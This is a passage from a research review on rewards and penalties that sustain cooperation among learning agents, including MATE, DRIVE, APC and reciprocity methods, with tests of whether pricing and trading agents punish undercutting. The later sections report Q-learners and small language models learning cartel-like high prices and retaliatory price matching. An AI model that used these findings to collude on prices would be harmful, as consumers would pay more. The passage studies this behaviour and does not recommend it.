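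The researchers first ran all the methods without changes. DRIVE and MATE agents took the highest share of their own coins in both Coin games and did best in Harvest, where MATE was slightly ahead. This supports the earlier finding that MATE copes well with twelve agents, though performance in Harvest was measured only by sustainability.

Once the rewards changed, MATE kept its level of cooperation in only one of sixteen cases, Harvest under the linear increase. In the rest, cooperation fell significantly, sometimes below the level of naive learning. LIO coped with all four schedules in four-agent Coin but deteriorated in the other games, and the damped wave affected it most. The first three schedules made no significant difference to DRIVE. Under the damped wave, cooperation among DRIVE agents dipped when the multiplier neared zero, then quickly returned to its previous level. Cooperation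 among MATE agents did not recover from such dips.

A dip at those points is unavoidable because when the multiplier is zero, defecting brings no more than cooperating and there is no dilemma. DRIVE agents resumed cooperating afterwards without anyone adjusting a setting, which is more informative than the dip.

Naive learners were a hard baseline to beat in this experiment. All the methods rescaled their returns in each epoch, so changes in the scale of the rewards didn't affect how a naive learner trained. A MATE agent adds a token of fixed size before this rescaling, so the token's size relative to the game's rewards changes whenever the rewards do. The fixed token made MATE agents vulnerable to these changes, and at some scales they would have done better without it.

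### Where MATE's token fails

The payoff table for MATE predicts some of these failures in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the multiplier is c, the token has to be at least c to remove fear and at least c/3 to remove greed. With a token of 1 and the linear increase, fear returns as soon as training starts, and greed returns after epoch 2,000, when the multiplier passes 3. Under the stepped schedule, the token is too small to remove either from the first epoch. The multiplier then rises only from 10 to 13 until almost the end of training, so this schedule mostly tests a token that is wrong for the scale and provides little evidence about adapting to change.

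MATE deteriorated under exponential decay, although the table predicts no trouble there. The condition sets a minimum for the token but no maximum, and a token of 1 exceeds both thresholds by more and more as the payoffs shrink. Around epoch 700, when the payoffs have halved, the token becomes large enough for a victim that expects mutual cooperation to accept, and the penalty disappears. Later, the payoffs are so small that an agent's training reward consists almost entirely of tokens. This is the same problem as the oversized token, but here it arises because the payoffs shrink.

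### The rivals DRIVE faced

The third rival method was inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues designed for Harvest and Cleanup. It reduces an agent's training reward when the agent earns less or more than others, with a separate coefficient setting the size of each deduction. Altmann and colleagues used the same coefficients as Hughes and colleagues, 5 for earning less and 0.05 for earning more.

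These settings cannot work in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that exploits a cooperator earns 3 points more than its victim, so it loses 0.05 × 3 and trains on −0.15. That still beats the −1 from mutual cooperation, so greed is almost unchanged. The victim loses 5 × 3 and trains on −18, which greatly increases fear. The second coefficient, here 0.05, would have to be at least 1/3 to remove greed. Altmann and colleagues say the scheme needs careful tuning, and its failure here shows only that nobody had tuned it for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

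Inequity aversion also deteriorated in both Coin games when the rewards changed, and it never outperformed naive learning there. In theory it should have been as immune to rescaling as DRIVE, because it also uses differences between agents' rewards. Its deterioration must have another cause, perhaps how the agents learned or tracked the rewards.

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE only with the fixed-token version of MATE. They left out a closer rival, MEDIATE, which is designed to fit the token to the scale of the rewards and had already done well in the scaled-down Coin game. Their results are good evidence against using a fixed token, but they don't show whether exchanging reward differences works better than adjusting the token.

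Every agent's rewards also changed together, which is the kind of change the DRIVE theorem covers. The researchers did not simulate a fault in one agent's sensor, or agents that stay silent or report false differences, though they did analyse silence and false reports on paper. DRIVE has therefore passed a test that MATE failed but, unlike MATE, has not been tested with rule-breaking or lost messages.

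### Isolating the penalty

Phan and colleagues conclude that MATE achieves and maintains more cooperation than earlier schemes, and they attribute this largely to reciprocity, including penalties. Most of their data support the first claim. They infer the second from comparisons between whole schemes that differ in many respects.

MATE agents use a fixed token from the first episode, whereas LIO agents have to learn how much reward to give. LIO agents see everyone's actions, while MATE agents rely on their own rewards and predictions. MATE agents count only the largest request and the lowest response they receive, while LIO agents add up all their rewards. Gifting uses up a turn that the agent could have spent on another action. Any of these differences might matter more than the penalty.

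The sizes of the incentives differed as well. In Harvest, Phan and colleagues capped what one LIO agent could give another at 0.25 per step, following the original LIO study, while MATE's tokens were worth 1. When they cut MATE's token to 0.25, MATE was less efficient and less sustainable than LIO. That comparison was also uneven, because a LIO agent with eleven partners could receive up to 2.75 per step and a MATE agent with the smaller token only 0.5. Still, it shows that MATE's lead over LIO in the crowded version of Harvest depended on the size of its token, and a larger token increases rewards and penalties equally.

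The MATE researchers chose the general training settings based on LIO and naive learning, not MATE, so poor tuning of the competing methods is unlikely to explain MATE's results.

The variants of MATE that researchers have tried do not show whether penalising non-reciprocators stabilises cooperation, because none of them removes the penalties for every agent while keeping the rewards. The simple version changes the check but keeps the penalties. The MEDIATE experiments change how agents choose the token. Setting the token to zero removes the rewards as well as the penalties. In the rule-breaking runs, only one agent avoids the penalties, and the others still penalise each other.

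A direct test would keep everything in MATE the same and change only the responses. In the simplest version, an agent whose token a neighbour rejects would get 0 instead of −1. That would show what happens without penalties, but it would also weaken the overall incentive to cooperate, so a drop in cooperation could have either cause. A second version could correct for this by paying 2 for an accepted token and 0 for a rejected one. The gap between acceptance and rejection would then be 2 points, as in the original. With the standard payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

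| | Original MATE | Accepted +1, rejected 0 | Accepted +2, rejected 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Exploiting a cooperator | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of cooperating with a cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The payoffs against a defector are the same in all three versions. If groups using the last version also stayed stable in twelve-agent Harvest, the strength of the incentive would be the likely reason for MATE's success, and penalties would be optional. If they declined while groups using the original stayed stable, that would be good evidence that a negative reward has an effect that withholding a reward can't. The researchers would also need to count how many tokens agents reject, because their published measures cover only the results of the game. Penalties may be rare in Harvest, where no single action directly reduces another agent's points.

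A test with a rule-breaker could also favour the last version, which has no penalties. In the original, a defector gains by staying silent, because it gets 0 instead of −1. Without penalties, it gets 0 whether or not it sends a request, so it has no reason to stay silent.

### Cooperation under disruption without penalties

Reward functions, as well as penalties, can keep cooperation going when conditions change. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) used a harvesting game whose basic version has two agents and one tree of 16 apples. They scored each recorded run against a run without disruption, comparing how much each agent ate, how many apples remained, how equal the shares were and how long agents went between meals. The score falls sharply if any of these measures is poor.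 They then fitted a reward function that gives higher totals to the better-scoring runs, and trained new agents on it.

Agents trained on a mixture of this reward and their own individual reward depleted the apples less often under disruption and maintained the group's performance, even though none of them could penalise another. However, a designer gave all the agents the new reward, which requires control over how each of them trains. Nobody has that control when agents have separate owners, and an owner could return its agent to its individual reward. The experiment shows that resilience does not always require penalties between agents, but it doesn't show that agents left to reward each other would be resilient without them.

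### Rewards and penalties that nobody pays for

Sending a token does not reduce a MATE agent's own reward. Phan and colleagues calculate that a group of N agents with tokens worth x can create up to 2Nx in extra reward at each step. For twelve agents with tokens worth 1, that is 24 points per step, or the reward for two apples per agent. The efficiency scores exclude this extra reward, so it does not directly inflate MATE's results.

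Zero-sum gifting was the only rival method in the MATE study that deducted the full value of each gift from the giver's reward. MATE's senders lose nothing when they send a token, so when MATE outperforms zero-sum gifting, this difference is as good an explanation as penalties. Sun and colleagues' theorem on rewards that agents give out of their own gives a reason to expect that deducting tokens from the sender's reward would matter, since their agents gave less to reliable partners if learning was too slow to make giving worthwhile. An agent that follows MATE's rules cannot give less, because the protocol fixes the size of the token and when to send it, but with deductions its owner would have a new reason to break those rules.

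DRIVE is different in the two-agent games, where one agent gains whatever the other loses. But this transfer is automatic, so no agent decides whether enforcing cooperation is worthwhile.

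## Simulations in which agents choose whom to penalise

In MATE and DRIVE, a fixed rule determines who loses reward. Other schemes let the agents decide, so they have to learn what counts as an offence and, in some cases, whether punishing it is worth the reward they give up. Many of these agents learned to cooperate, but some also learned to fine cooperators, and others punished partners that were acting in good faith.

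### Fines in groups of up to 128 agents

In the penalty game, an agent names an action to fine and collects the fine if its partner takes that action. Schmid and colleagues tested it on naive learners. In the two-player games, the agents remembered nothing from earlier rounds, so they could not retaliate by defecting. Across 100 runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could fine each other settled on full cooperation after about 500 of 4,000 steps. Without fines, some runs ended in mutual defection. Fines also brought the agents close to the best possible total payoff in Chicken, but added little in the Stag Hunt, where agents already did nearly as well as possible without them.

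When agents could reward the named action instead of fining it, learning became less stable. Some reward sizes increased cooperation, while others produced little or none.

The simulations of larger groups used a public goods game. Each cooperator contributes 1 point, the total doubles, and all members share it equally. At every step the agents pair up at random, and each can fine one of its partner's actions. With fines, more than 90% of agents cooperated in groups of 32, 64 and 128, whereas cooperation was low and unstable without them. Larger fines worked better than smaller ones.

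The simulation may have used different payoffs from the published ones, which could make those fines less extreme than they look. Under the published payoffs, a defector in a group of 64 saves 1 point and loses 2/64 of a point from its share, so it gains about 0.97, while the largest fine was 160. But those payoffs give 64 agents at most 64 points per step between them, and the charts show totals in the thousands. Totals of that size would fit a contribution worth 64 points, and the charts for 32 and 128 agents follow the same pattern. If a contribution was worth 64 points, defecting would gain 62 points, and the largest fine would be about two and a half times that gain.

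### Who collects the fines

By the end of training with 64 agents and a fine of 160, roughly 50 agents cooperated and fined defection. About 10 cooperated and fined cooperation, and about 4 defected and fined cooperation. Since pairs form at random, these numbers determine what each kind of agent collects and pays in fines per step:

| What the agent does | Agents | Collects | Pays | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
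| Cooperates, fines defection | 50 | 10 | 36 | −25 |
| Cooperates, fines cooperation | 10 | 150 | 33 | +117 |
| Defects, fines cooperation | 4 | 152 | 127 | +25 |

The agents that enforced cooperation did worst. Any of them could have gained about 140 points per step by fining cooperation instead, but by then they had almost stopped exploring. Fines only move reward between agents, so the group's total reward does not reveal the problem. Even with a cooperation rate above 90%, agents steadily punished others for cooperating, which is known as antisocial punishment.

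The cycles in the two-player game also cast doubt on whether fines make cooperation stable. Schmid and colleagues found them by working out which strategy would spread through a population using another. Without fines, defection takes over and stays, so there is no cycle.

In another test, only some of the 16 agents could impose fines. Late in training, agents that could fine earned more than those that could not, however many of each there were. Self-interested owners would therefore want their agents to be able to fine. But when between about 8 and 12 agents had this ability, each additional one lowered the others' returns.

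### Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* removes the reward for punishing. In its method, APC, an agent gives up some of its own reward for every penalty it imposes, so wasted penalties leave it worse off.

An APC agent first learns to detect defection by training a neural network to pick out the actions by another agent that would hurt it most in the current situation. The network gives each possible action a probability, and the agent treats an action as a defection if its probability is above average, which is 1/5 when there are five possible actions. The agent then freezes the network and starts learning how to play.

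The size of the penalty depends on how the partner's action compares with the most harmful one. If the network gives the most harmful action a probability of 0.5 and the partner's action 0.25, the agent imposes half the full penalty and loses half the payoff it would lose by imposing the full one. In a public goods game that allowed partial contributions, agents imposed the full penalty for giving nothing, 79% of it for giving 0.1, 70% for giving 0.2 and none for giving the full amount.

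APC also adjusts how often an agent punishes. It divides time into windows and checks in each one whether the partner defected less than before. Unless defections were already close to zero, punishment counts as having failed in any window where they did not fall. The chance of punishing a defection starts at 1 and then equals the share of past windows in which punishment did not fail.

APC agents provably converge to cooperation in a repeated public goods game. With five players and a multiplier of 3, a player who contributes 1 point gets back only 0.6, so defecting gains 0.4. Fines from the other four players outweigh this gain if each fine exceeds 0.1. In simulations, a fine of 0.2 was enough only if punishing cost 0.4 or less, while fines of 0.3 or more worked at every cost tested, up to 1.4. The proof doesn't capture this effect of cost because it assumes that an agent spends the same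 on punishing whether or not it contributes.

In APC, a formula determines when an agent punishes, and the agent learns only how to play. APC therefore does not show that a self-interested agent would choose to give up payoff to punish others. Second-order free-riding, in which an agent avoids that loss by leaving punishment to others, could appear only if an agent's owner removed the formula.

### How much depends on accurate detection

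The researchers tested APC in four games, with five runs of each:

- **Coin** is the two-agent game described earlier.
- **Snowdrift** has four agents. Clearing a pile of snow gives everyone 6 points but costs the agent that clears it 4.
- **Stag hunt** also has four agents. At least two must work together to catch a stag worth 10 shared points, while one agent can catch a hare worth 1.
- **Foraging** has twelve agents. Some can take forbidden berries worth 4 points, which permanently lowers the value of ordinary berries from 3 points to 1.

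APC groups earned the most in all four games. Schmid and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary independent learners in every game except Coin, because agents pursued the rewards for penalising and neglected the game. The scores leave out penalties and what agents give up to impose them, so methods that punish often look better than they would if both were counted.

Two further comparisons each removed one part of APC. The first replaced the detector with an untrained network. In the second, agents punished every defection they detected, even when punishing it did little good.

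| Group reward | Coin | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full APC | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439 |
| Untrained detector | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 61 |
| Always punishes | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 439 |

Penalties aimed by an untrained network were almost useless, which fits the earlier calculation that poorly targeted penalties need to be much larger. Adjusting the frequency made no difference when all the agents used APC, because there was soon little to punish. The researchers did not test penalties of a single size, so it remains unclear how much matching the penalty to the offence helps.

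The adjustment did matter against opponents programmed to defect every time. APC agents punished them often at first and then less and less, so they lost less of their own payoff to penalties that changed nothing. But it also means the most persistent defectors face the fewest penalties. An owner who knew the rule could train its agent to keep defecting until the punishment faded. The tests did not include an opponent trained this way.

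### Agents that learn whether to punish

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023), agents learned whether punishing was worthwhile. Groups of five played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and after each round an agent could punish its partner, an outsider to the interaction, or either, depending on the experiment. Agents could punish cooperators as well as defectors.

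Punishing took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target. If the target had defected, the punisher got back 7 points in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in another, for a net gain of 2. Punishing a defector also improved the punisher's public reputation, while punishing a cooperator damaged it. In some experiments, agents used these reputations to choose partners.

Punishment between partners increased cooperation, and more so when agents could choose their partners. Punishment by third parties led to even more cooperation, but groups that relied on punishment between partners earned more in total.

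These agents had an incentive to leave punishment to others, at least in the version where punishing a defector brought a net loss. But they did not have to work out what deserved punishment, because the simulation labelled each target as a cooperator or a defector and deducted far more from an agent's reward for punishing a cooperator.

### Reciprocating through ordinary moves

Agents can also respond to defection without any power to change each other's rewards. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built agents called Reciprocators, which keep a running account of how they and their partner have affected each other. An action's influence is the change it makes to the other agent's expected return, compared with what the acting agent would usually do. After each step:

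balance ← balance + (partner's influence on the agent) − (agent's influence on the partner)

The Reciprocator receives an extra training reward equal to the existing balance multiplied by the influence of its next action on the partner. If the partner takes a coin and lowers the Reciprocator's expected return by 2, the balance is −2. If the Reciprocator then lowers the partner's expected return by 1, it receives −2 × −1 = 2 points of extra reward, and the balance rises to −1. Helping the partner while the balance is negative would bring a negative extra reward. Retaliation is therefore rewarded only until the balance returns to zero.

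Zhou and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. One opponent was LOLA, Foerster and colleagues' method, which anticipates how its partner will learn. Another was MFOS, which practises against a type of learner over many complete training runs before it plays. Each cell gives the agent's average score, followed by its opponent's:

| Opponent | Reciprocator | Naive learner |
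|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.03, −1.06 | −1.98, −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.05, −1.08 | −1.52, −1.30 |
| MFOS | −1.06, −0.98 | −1.88, −0.65 |

MFOS exploited the naive learner heavily but outscored the Reciprocator by only 0.08 points per round. In Coin, two Reciprocators learned to take mostly their own coins and earned about 8 points per 32 steps. Zhou and colleagues compare this with about 2 for a version of LOLA that has to estimate its opponent's policy.

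Cooperation with a naive learner was less steady when the agents learned from sampled rounds instead of the game's exact formula. Once the naive learner cooperated predictably, its moves matched what the Reciprocator expected, so its measured influence fell to zero. The extra reward faded, and the Reciprocator began to exploit its partner. The partner then defected more, the extra reward returned, cooperation recovered, and the cycle repeated.

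The Reciprocator needs to see its partner's rewards, which separate owners might not disclose. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. Its agent, RQA, sees its partner's actions but only its own rewards. RQA estimates what an outcome is worth to the partner by calculating what the outcome would be worth to itself if their roles were reversed. This works only if the two agents have similar actions and aims, although their exact payoffs can differ.

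RQA learns a cooperative policy, trained on the sum of its own return and its partner's estimated return, and an adversarial policy, trained on its own return minus that estimate. It starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a tally of how far the partner's moves fall short of those expected from a cooperative partner. When the tally passes a threshold, RQA plays the adversarial policy for a fixed number of steps, then clears the tally and cooperates again.

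### What retaliation adds

The RQA experiments include a comparison that the MATE studies lack: the same kind of agent with and without its response to defection. Its partner was a selfish learner trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Without retaliation, RQA earned 0.7 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma and its partner 3.7, close to the 4 points for exploiting a cooperator every time. Adding up both agents' rewards shows what retaliation did for the pair:

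| Combined reward | Two PPO agents | PPO and RQA without retaliation | PPO and RQA with retaliation | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 4.4 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 6.7 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 13.4 | 16.8 | 20 |
| CleanUp-Lite | 14 | 18 | 16 | not given |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, both players receive the lower one, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. A player who names 10 is open to exploitation, much like a player who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

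In these three games, an agent that retaliated protected itself and taught its partner to cooperate, even while both were still learning. This is good evidence that responding to non-reciprocation can stabilise cooperation between two agents. But the agent retaliated by defecting, not by imposing a separate penalty, so the result weakens the argument that learning agents need penalties because defecting in return works too slowly.

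Results differed in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup in which an RQA agent could briefly disable its partner with a beam. The agent attempted this about 60,000 times during training with retaliation, compared with 31,000 without. The partner cleaned somewhat more with retaliation, but the combined reward was no higher. The margins of error overlap, so we cannot conclude that retaliation did harm. Morri and colleagues suggest that retaliation helps less when the main difficulty is dividing up the work, because a disabled partner cannot clean.

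All these tests had two players, so an agent always knew who had defected. With more players, retaliation by defecting also hurts those who cooperated, so a targeted penalty would still have the advantage of sparing them.

### Punishing in good faith

An agent that punishes defection needs some standard for recognising it. In APC the standard is harm to the agent itself, and in RQA it is a shortfall from what the agent expects of a cooperative partner. The right standard is obvious in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that in more complex settings agents may disagree about whether behaviour is fair or exploitative, even if they can all see all the payoffs.

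Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, showed how a disagreement over norms can set off punishment. They used a version of the game Coin with two kinds of coin. Agents can collect a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. A disagreement coin goes to a single agent. The pair earn the most if they always take the cooperation coin, but an agent that also cares about equality will occasionally let the agent who benefits less take a disagreement coin.

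Each agent in the experiment followed one of these standards and punished departures from it. When partners attempted equality, agents trained to maximise the total sometimes treated this as defection and retaliated. Outcomes were scored from 0, where cooperation has broken down, to 1, the best outcome by at least one of the standards. Pairs that shared a standard scored 0.82 or 0.95, while a mismatched pair scored 0.12. But when the two mismatched
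players swapped standards, they scored 0.92, presumably because the disadvantaged agent then asked for nothing extra.

More accurate detection or a larger penalty would not solve this problem, because each agent correctly detects a breach of its own standard. The term "non-reciprocal opponent" is also harder to apply when standards differ, because an agent may return what it considers a fair share of the benefits of cooperation and its partner may still penalise it.

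Stastny and colleagues propose agents that accept more than one standard. Such an agent punishes its partner only if the partner's behaviour fits none of the standards on its list. If the behaviour fits a standard other than the one the agent is using, the agent chooses again from the list. In the pair that scored 0.12, making one agent flexible in this way raised the score to 0.69, and making the other flexible raised it to 0.91.

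A flexible agent ends up adopting the standard of an inflexible partner. Each owner therefore has a reason to deploy an agent that accepts only the standard that favours that owner, and if both owners do so, cooperation fails again. Stastny and colleagues argue that there is a fundamental trade-off between cooperating well with many kinds of partner and avoiding exploitation by some of them.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for agents that can read each other's code. Suppose agents A and B have to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each insists on its favourite, they don't meet and both get nothing. A program that can renegotiate begins by working out what would happen if both agents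 insisted. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement, such as the third slot, they choose it instead.

Each agent can still bargain as hard as before, because renegotiation starts only after the original demands have clashed. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the agents believe, each agent prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least to a guaranteed minimum. This minimum is the lowest payoff that the agent receives in any efficient outcome, where an outcome is efficient if neither agent can do better without the other doing worse. In the example, the minimum is 1 point each. The agents need not agree on what is fair, but the proof assumes that they can read each other's code and do not expect to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. The second assumption might fail if agents treat any departure from their own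 standard as defection.

### Learning a standard from public sanctions

Agents could instead learn a common standard from one another. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), every agent saw whom the others punished and what the target had been doing. Each agent trained a classifier on these events to predict which behaviour the group would punish. The agent then received extra reward for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicted the group would punish, and lost reward for punishing anything else.

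One test was a berry-growing game with sixteen agents. Half preferred red berries and half preferred green, but all berries grew faster if one colour dominated. Agents with the classifier were more likely to agree on a colour, and they earned more than agents without it, even counting the penalties they suffered. They fired their punishing beam about as often as the others, so the improvement came from better choices of whom to punish.

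The agents sometimes settled on blue, which was no agent's favourite colour. If they happened to plant blue early on and punished free-riders, the classifier learned to classify planting blue as approved, and further punishment entrenched it. This illustrates, among learning agents, Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can stabilise almost any rule.

The method also depended on when the agents stopped learning what to punish. Vinitsky and colleagues normally froze the classifier partway through training. When they let it keep learning in a variant of Cleanup, the group's reward rose early and then quickly declined. They suggest that once an offence becomes rare, the classifier may stop recognising it, which allows the offence to return. Another possibility is that agents kept punishing cooperators by accident while exploring, and the classifier learned to recommend punishing them. Agents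 that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than those with the full public record.

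## Tests of whether pricing and trading agents punish undercutting

The case for penalties assumes that agents learn from being punished and, where no protocol punishes defection, that they learn to do so themselves. Researchers can test both assumptions with software that sets prices. Two sellers cooperate by keeping their prices high, and either can gain by undercutting the other. The undercut seller can punish this only by lowering its own price, so its punishment is also a defection rather than a separate penalty.

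### Forcing an agent to deviate

Researchers test for punishment directly, because high prices alone do not prove that agents punish undercutting. They train two agents, switch off learning and force one to cut its price for a single period. Both agents then follow their learned policies. The researchers measure how the other agent responds and whether the agent that cut its price ends up with more profit than it would have had without the cut.

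Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, run two copies of the same market with the same random draws and force one seller to cut its price in only one copy. If that seller cuts its price from 1.81 to 1.63, and the other seller charges 1.63 in that copy but 1.81 in the undisturbed one, the other seller has matched the cut in full, which counts as a response of 1. A seller that cares only about its current profit would also lower its price, by 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than this and the deviation is unprofitable. As a check, they tested a language model that they had told to punish price cuts. Its response was 1.72, and the deviator lost money.

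### Q-learners in two markets

Much of this research uses a pricing game from a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues. Two sellers choose among 15 prices, and each sees both prices from the previous period. Each unit costs 1 to supply. If both sellers charge the competitive price, about 1.47, neither can earn more in that round by changing its price alone. Their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.93. The sellers are Q-learners, which keep a table of estimates of how much each price will earn in the long run, given the previous period's prices.

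In Tran and Yu's test of this game, Q-learners responded to a deviator's price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the deviation lost money. This is what we would expect if penalties stabilise cooperation.

The same type of learner did not punish in a trading game. Two traders know what an asset is worth, and heavy trading by either moves the price against both. They earn more if both hold back, but each can gain by trading more. Across 600 simulated markets, the agents held back enough to close 86% of the gap between competitive trading and full cooperation. But when Tran and Yu forced one agent to deviate, the other did not react, and the deviator gained about 23% of a period's competitive profit.

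A learning error explains the restraint. Random orders from other traders sometimes made heavy trading look unprofitable, so the agents stopped trading heavily and never corrected the error. Agents that ignored the future, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, held back even more. The restraint disappeared when agents also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed. In a market with much less noise, agents did respond to a deviation, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

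### A response that deters only a single cut

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the pricing game and tested them with learning switched off. At first, the results looked like deterrence. When they forced one agent to cut its price, the other lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and the deviator lost money overall in 946. On average, the deviator gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards.

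But the agents responded similarly to a price rise. When the researchers forced one agent to charge the monopoly price, the other dropped below its usual price in 960 pairs. Prices then recovered, as they did after a cut, but this is weak evidence of forgiveness because in 914 pairs every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices. A rule that reacts to any change can still deter undercutting, but it also discourages a seller from moving towards fuller cooperation.

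The researchers then calculated each agent's best possible plan against its partner's fixed policy. This plan would have raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average, and at least one agent could have gained in all but one of the pairs. In five further pairs, trained until their policies settled, the average gain was 10.4%.

A longer plan of deviation can be profitable even if a single price cut is not, because after a forced cut the deviator returns to its own policy, which may respond poorly to the price war that follows. In the theory of repeated games, checking one-period deviations is enough only if the check covers every situation that could arise, including those that follow a deviation. The standard test starts only from the prices on which the pair has settled, so it can show that the other agent makes a single cut unprofitable, but not that every plan of deviation is unprofitable,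 which deterrence requires. These agents missed the larger gain because they had stopped exploring.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each of the 2,048 agents with a grim-trigger opponent, which stops cooperating permanently after one defection. Both sellers in each pair started at a cooperative price, but 1,577 of the agents undercut the opponent within four periods. The researchers conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent.

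The agents had trained with a different partner, and they could not learn from the retaliation because learning was switched off. Their undercutting therefore doesn't show that agents can't learn from punishment. Usui and Ueda's agent, which did learn while playing against grim trigger, came to cooperate. The undercutting also fits a more general failure to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, pairs that had trained together averaged 0.67, while agents from different training runs averaged 0.13. An owner therefore can't assume that an agent that cooperates with its training partner will cooperate with another owner's agent.

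### What language models learn from punishers and cheaters

Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices, using a method that makes an answer more likely if it earned more than the average across similar sessions. They trained the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, against three kinds of opponent and then paired it with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run against each opponent, with profits measured in units of one period's competitive profit:

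| Trained against | Profit per period | Response to a 10% cut | Deviator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A cheater | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In all three runs against tit-for-tat, the model learned to keep its price high because its cuts were punished, but it did not learn to punish cuts itself. Tit-for-tat never cuts its price first, so the model had no cuts to answer during training. Two copies of the model kept their prices high, but either could have undercut the other without any response.

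The cheater cut its price by 10 to 25% in about half of all periods. The model learned to match these cuts, and when two copies competed, this matching punished undercutting. It deterred only large cuts, since cuts of 20% lost money but cuts of up to 5% were profitable. A pair both kept its prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine runs, and only narrowly in two of those.

The model could have earned more by starting a price war, which stopped the cheating for ten periods. A war cost 27% of a period's competitive profit, but over a 16-period episode, answering cheats with wars earned about 5% more than matching them. In each run, the model responded to about 40,000 cheats and started a war only 5 to 23 times, too rarely to learn its value. When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of its responses with a war, the model learned to start wars in all four runs, but in three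 of them it did so mostly in situations like those where they had forced it to. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to start wars without help in 49 of 50 runs, but needed 30 times as much experience.

These results support building penalties into a protocol, as MATE and DRIVE do. Agents can learn from punishment that someone else imposes, but they may never discover a form of punishment that lowers their own reward at first and raises it only later.

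Untrained models rarely punished undercutting either. Of the nine prompted pricing agents that Tran and Yu tested, only GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, punished a price cut. It matched a 10% cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but did not retaliate, so written threats are poor evidence of what an agent will do.

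### Trading and electricity agents that seem to punish

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) provides stronger evidence for punishment. Two agents each have to sell 100 units of an asset in ten steps. Every sale lowers the price for both, so both do better if neither rushes. All ten trained pairs had lower costs than under competitive selling. To find a profitable deviation, the researchers trained a new agent against the original agents' fixed average selling schedule. They then forced one of the original agents to make the new agent's first trade.

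The other agent responded by selling more in steps 2 to 5. In all 10,000 test cases, the deviator lost more from this response than it had gained by deviating, while the punisher's own costs barely changed. Some nearby selling plans would have been better for the punisher and less harmful to the deviator, so the punisher was not simply choosing its most profitable reply.

The figure of 10,000 overstates the evidence. The policies were fixed and prices had almost no random noise, so the 500 repetitions for each pair were nearly identical. In effect, the study tested ten pairs, with each agent in a pair deviating once. The result held every time, but each deviation lasted only one forced trade, after which the deviator returned to its own policy. A longer deviation might still be profitable, as it was against the Q-learners.

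Koulouris and Campajola also report that similar deviations became rarer after about episode 18,000 of training, which they read as a sign of growing deterrence. But the training schedule reduced random exploration until episode 30,000, and this alone would have made such deviations less common.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four competing power generators in 18 market settings. In three settings that looked suitable for detecting collusion, they forced one generator to deviate. In two of these, the others lowered their bids, which reduced the deviator's profit, and later raised them again. In one of those settings, a generator barely reacted and left the punishing to the other two, which appears to be second-order free-riding. In the third setting, the deviator kept its gain, although prices there were also above the competitive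 level.

The researchers then retrained the agents with much less memory and almost no concern for future profit. The retrained agents did not punish undercutting, but their bids were not consistently lower. Limits on the transmission lines probably kept prices up by shielding some generators from competition.

### Why the results differ

An agent can punish a deviation only if it can detect one. Sellers in the pricing game see each other's exact prices, but the Q-learning traders saw only a total that included random orders. The agents in Koulouris and Campajola's study did not see each other's trades either, but with almost no noise they could infer them from the price and their own sales. Seeing each other's orders was not enough to make the untrained language models in Tran and Yu's study punish deviations unless they were told to.

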